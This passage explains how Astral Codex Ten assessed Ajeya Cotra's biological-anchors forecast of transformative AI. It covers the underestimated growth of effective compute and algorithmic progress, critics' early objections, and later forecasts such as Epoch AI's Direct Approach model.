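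Astral Codex Ten takes these figures from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's newer version of the model against data from 2020 to 2025. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Both versions projected that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap, and underestimating growth in raw compute accounts for most of the rest. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030.

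Cotra based the mistaken rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to train an image recognition network to AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months, a gain of about 70% a year. She thought this would overstate progress towards transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on improving an ImageNet score but not on improving general ability. She therefore lengthened the halving time to two to three years, but warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

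Cotra's reasons were sensible, but the true rate was higher than the one for AlexNet. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to how easy AlexNet's level of accuracy was to reach. Researchers had already found most of the simple improvements at that level, but many remained at the frontier. Erdil and Besiroglu's later ImageNet results fit this explanation, since the halving time in their model gets shorter as the required accuracy rises. Their overall estimate of a nine-month halving time equals a gain of about 150% a year. Better measurements of vision would have brought Cotra much closer to the right figure.

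Some critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and pointed out that the algorithm forecast rested on a single paper about ImageNet classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for important rates such as this one. Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift had happened by early 2026, but Yudkowsky was right that the date would probably come before 2050.

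Horizon length, which Cotra considered her biggest uncertainty, mattered less than she feared. AI systems can already handle tasks that take people more than a few seconds, so the shortest horizons look wrong, and according to Astral Codex Ten, horizons of years are probably unnecessary. The errors from the shortest and longest horizons largely cancel, so keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

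None of this tests the claim that a transformative model needs about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The corrected date of 2030 still depends on that figure, and Astral Codex Ten judges the date by its agreement with other current forecasts because transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. Even if it arrives around 2030, that won't show that the conversion from brains to networks was right, because a tenfold error in the conversion would shift the date by less than two years at recent growth rates.

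Some later forecasts avoid the conversion. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* treats spending, hardware prices and algorithms similarly to Cotra's, but it uses scaling laws, which describe how a network's errors fall as it gets more compute and data, to set a limit on the training compute. It therefore doesn't need an estimate for the brain or a comparison with vision.
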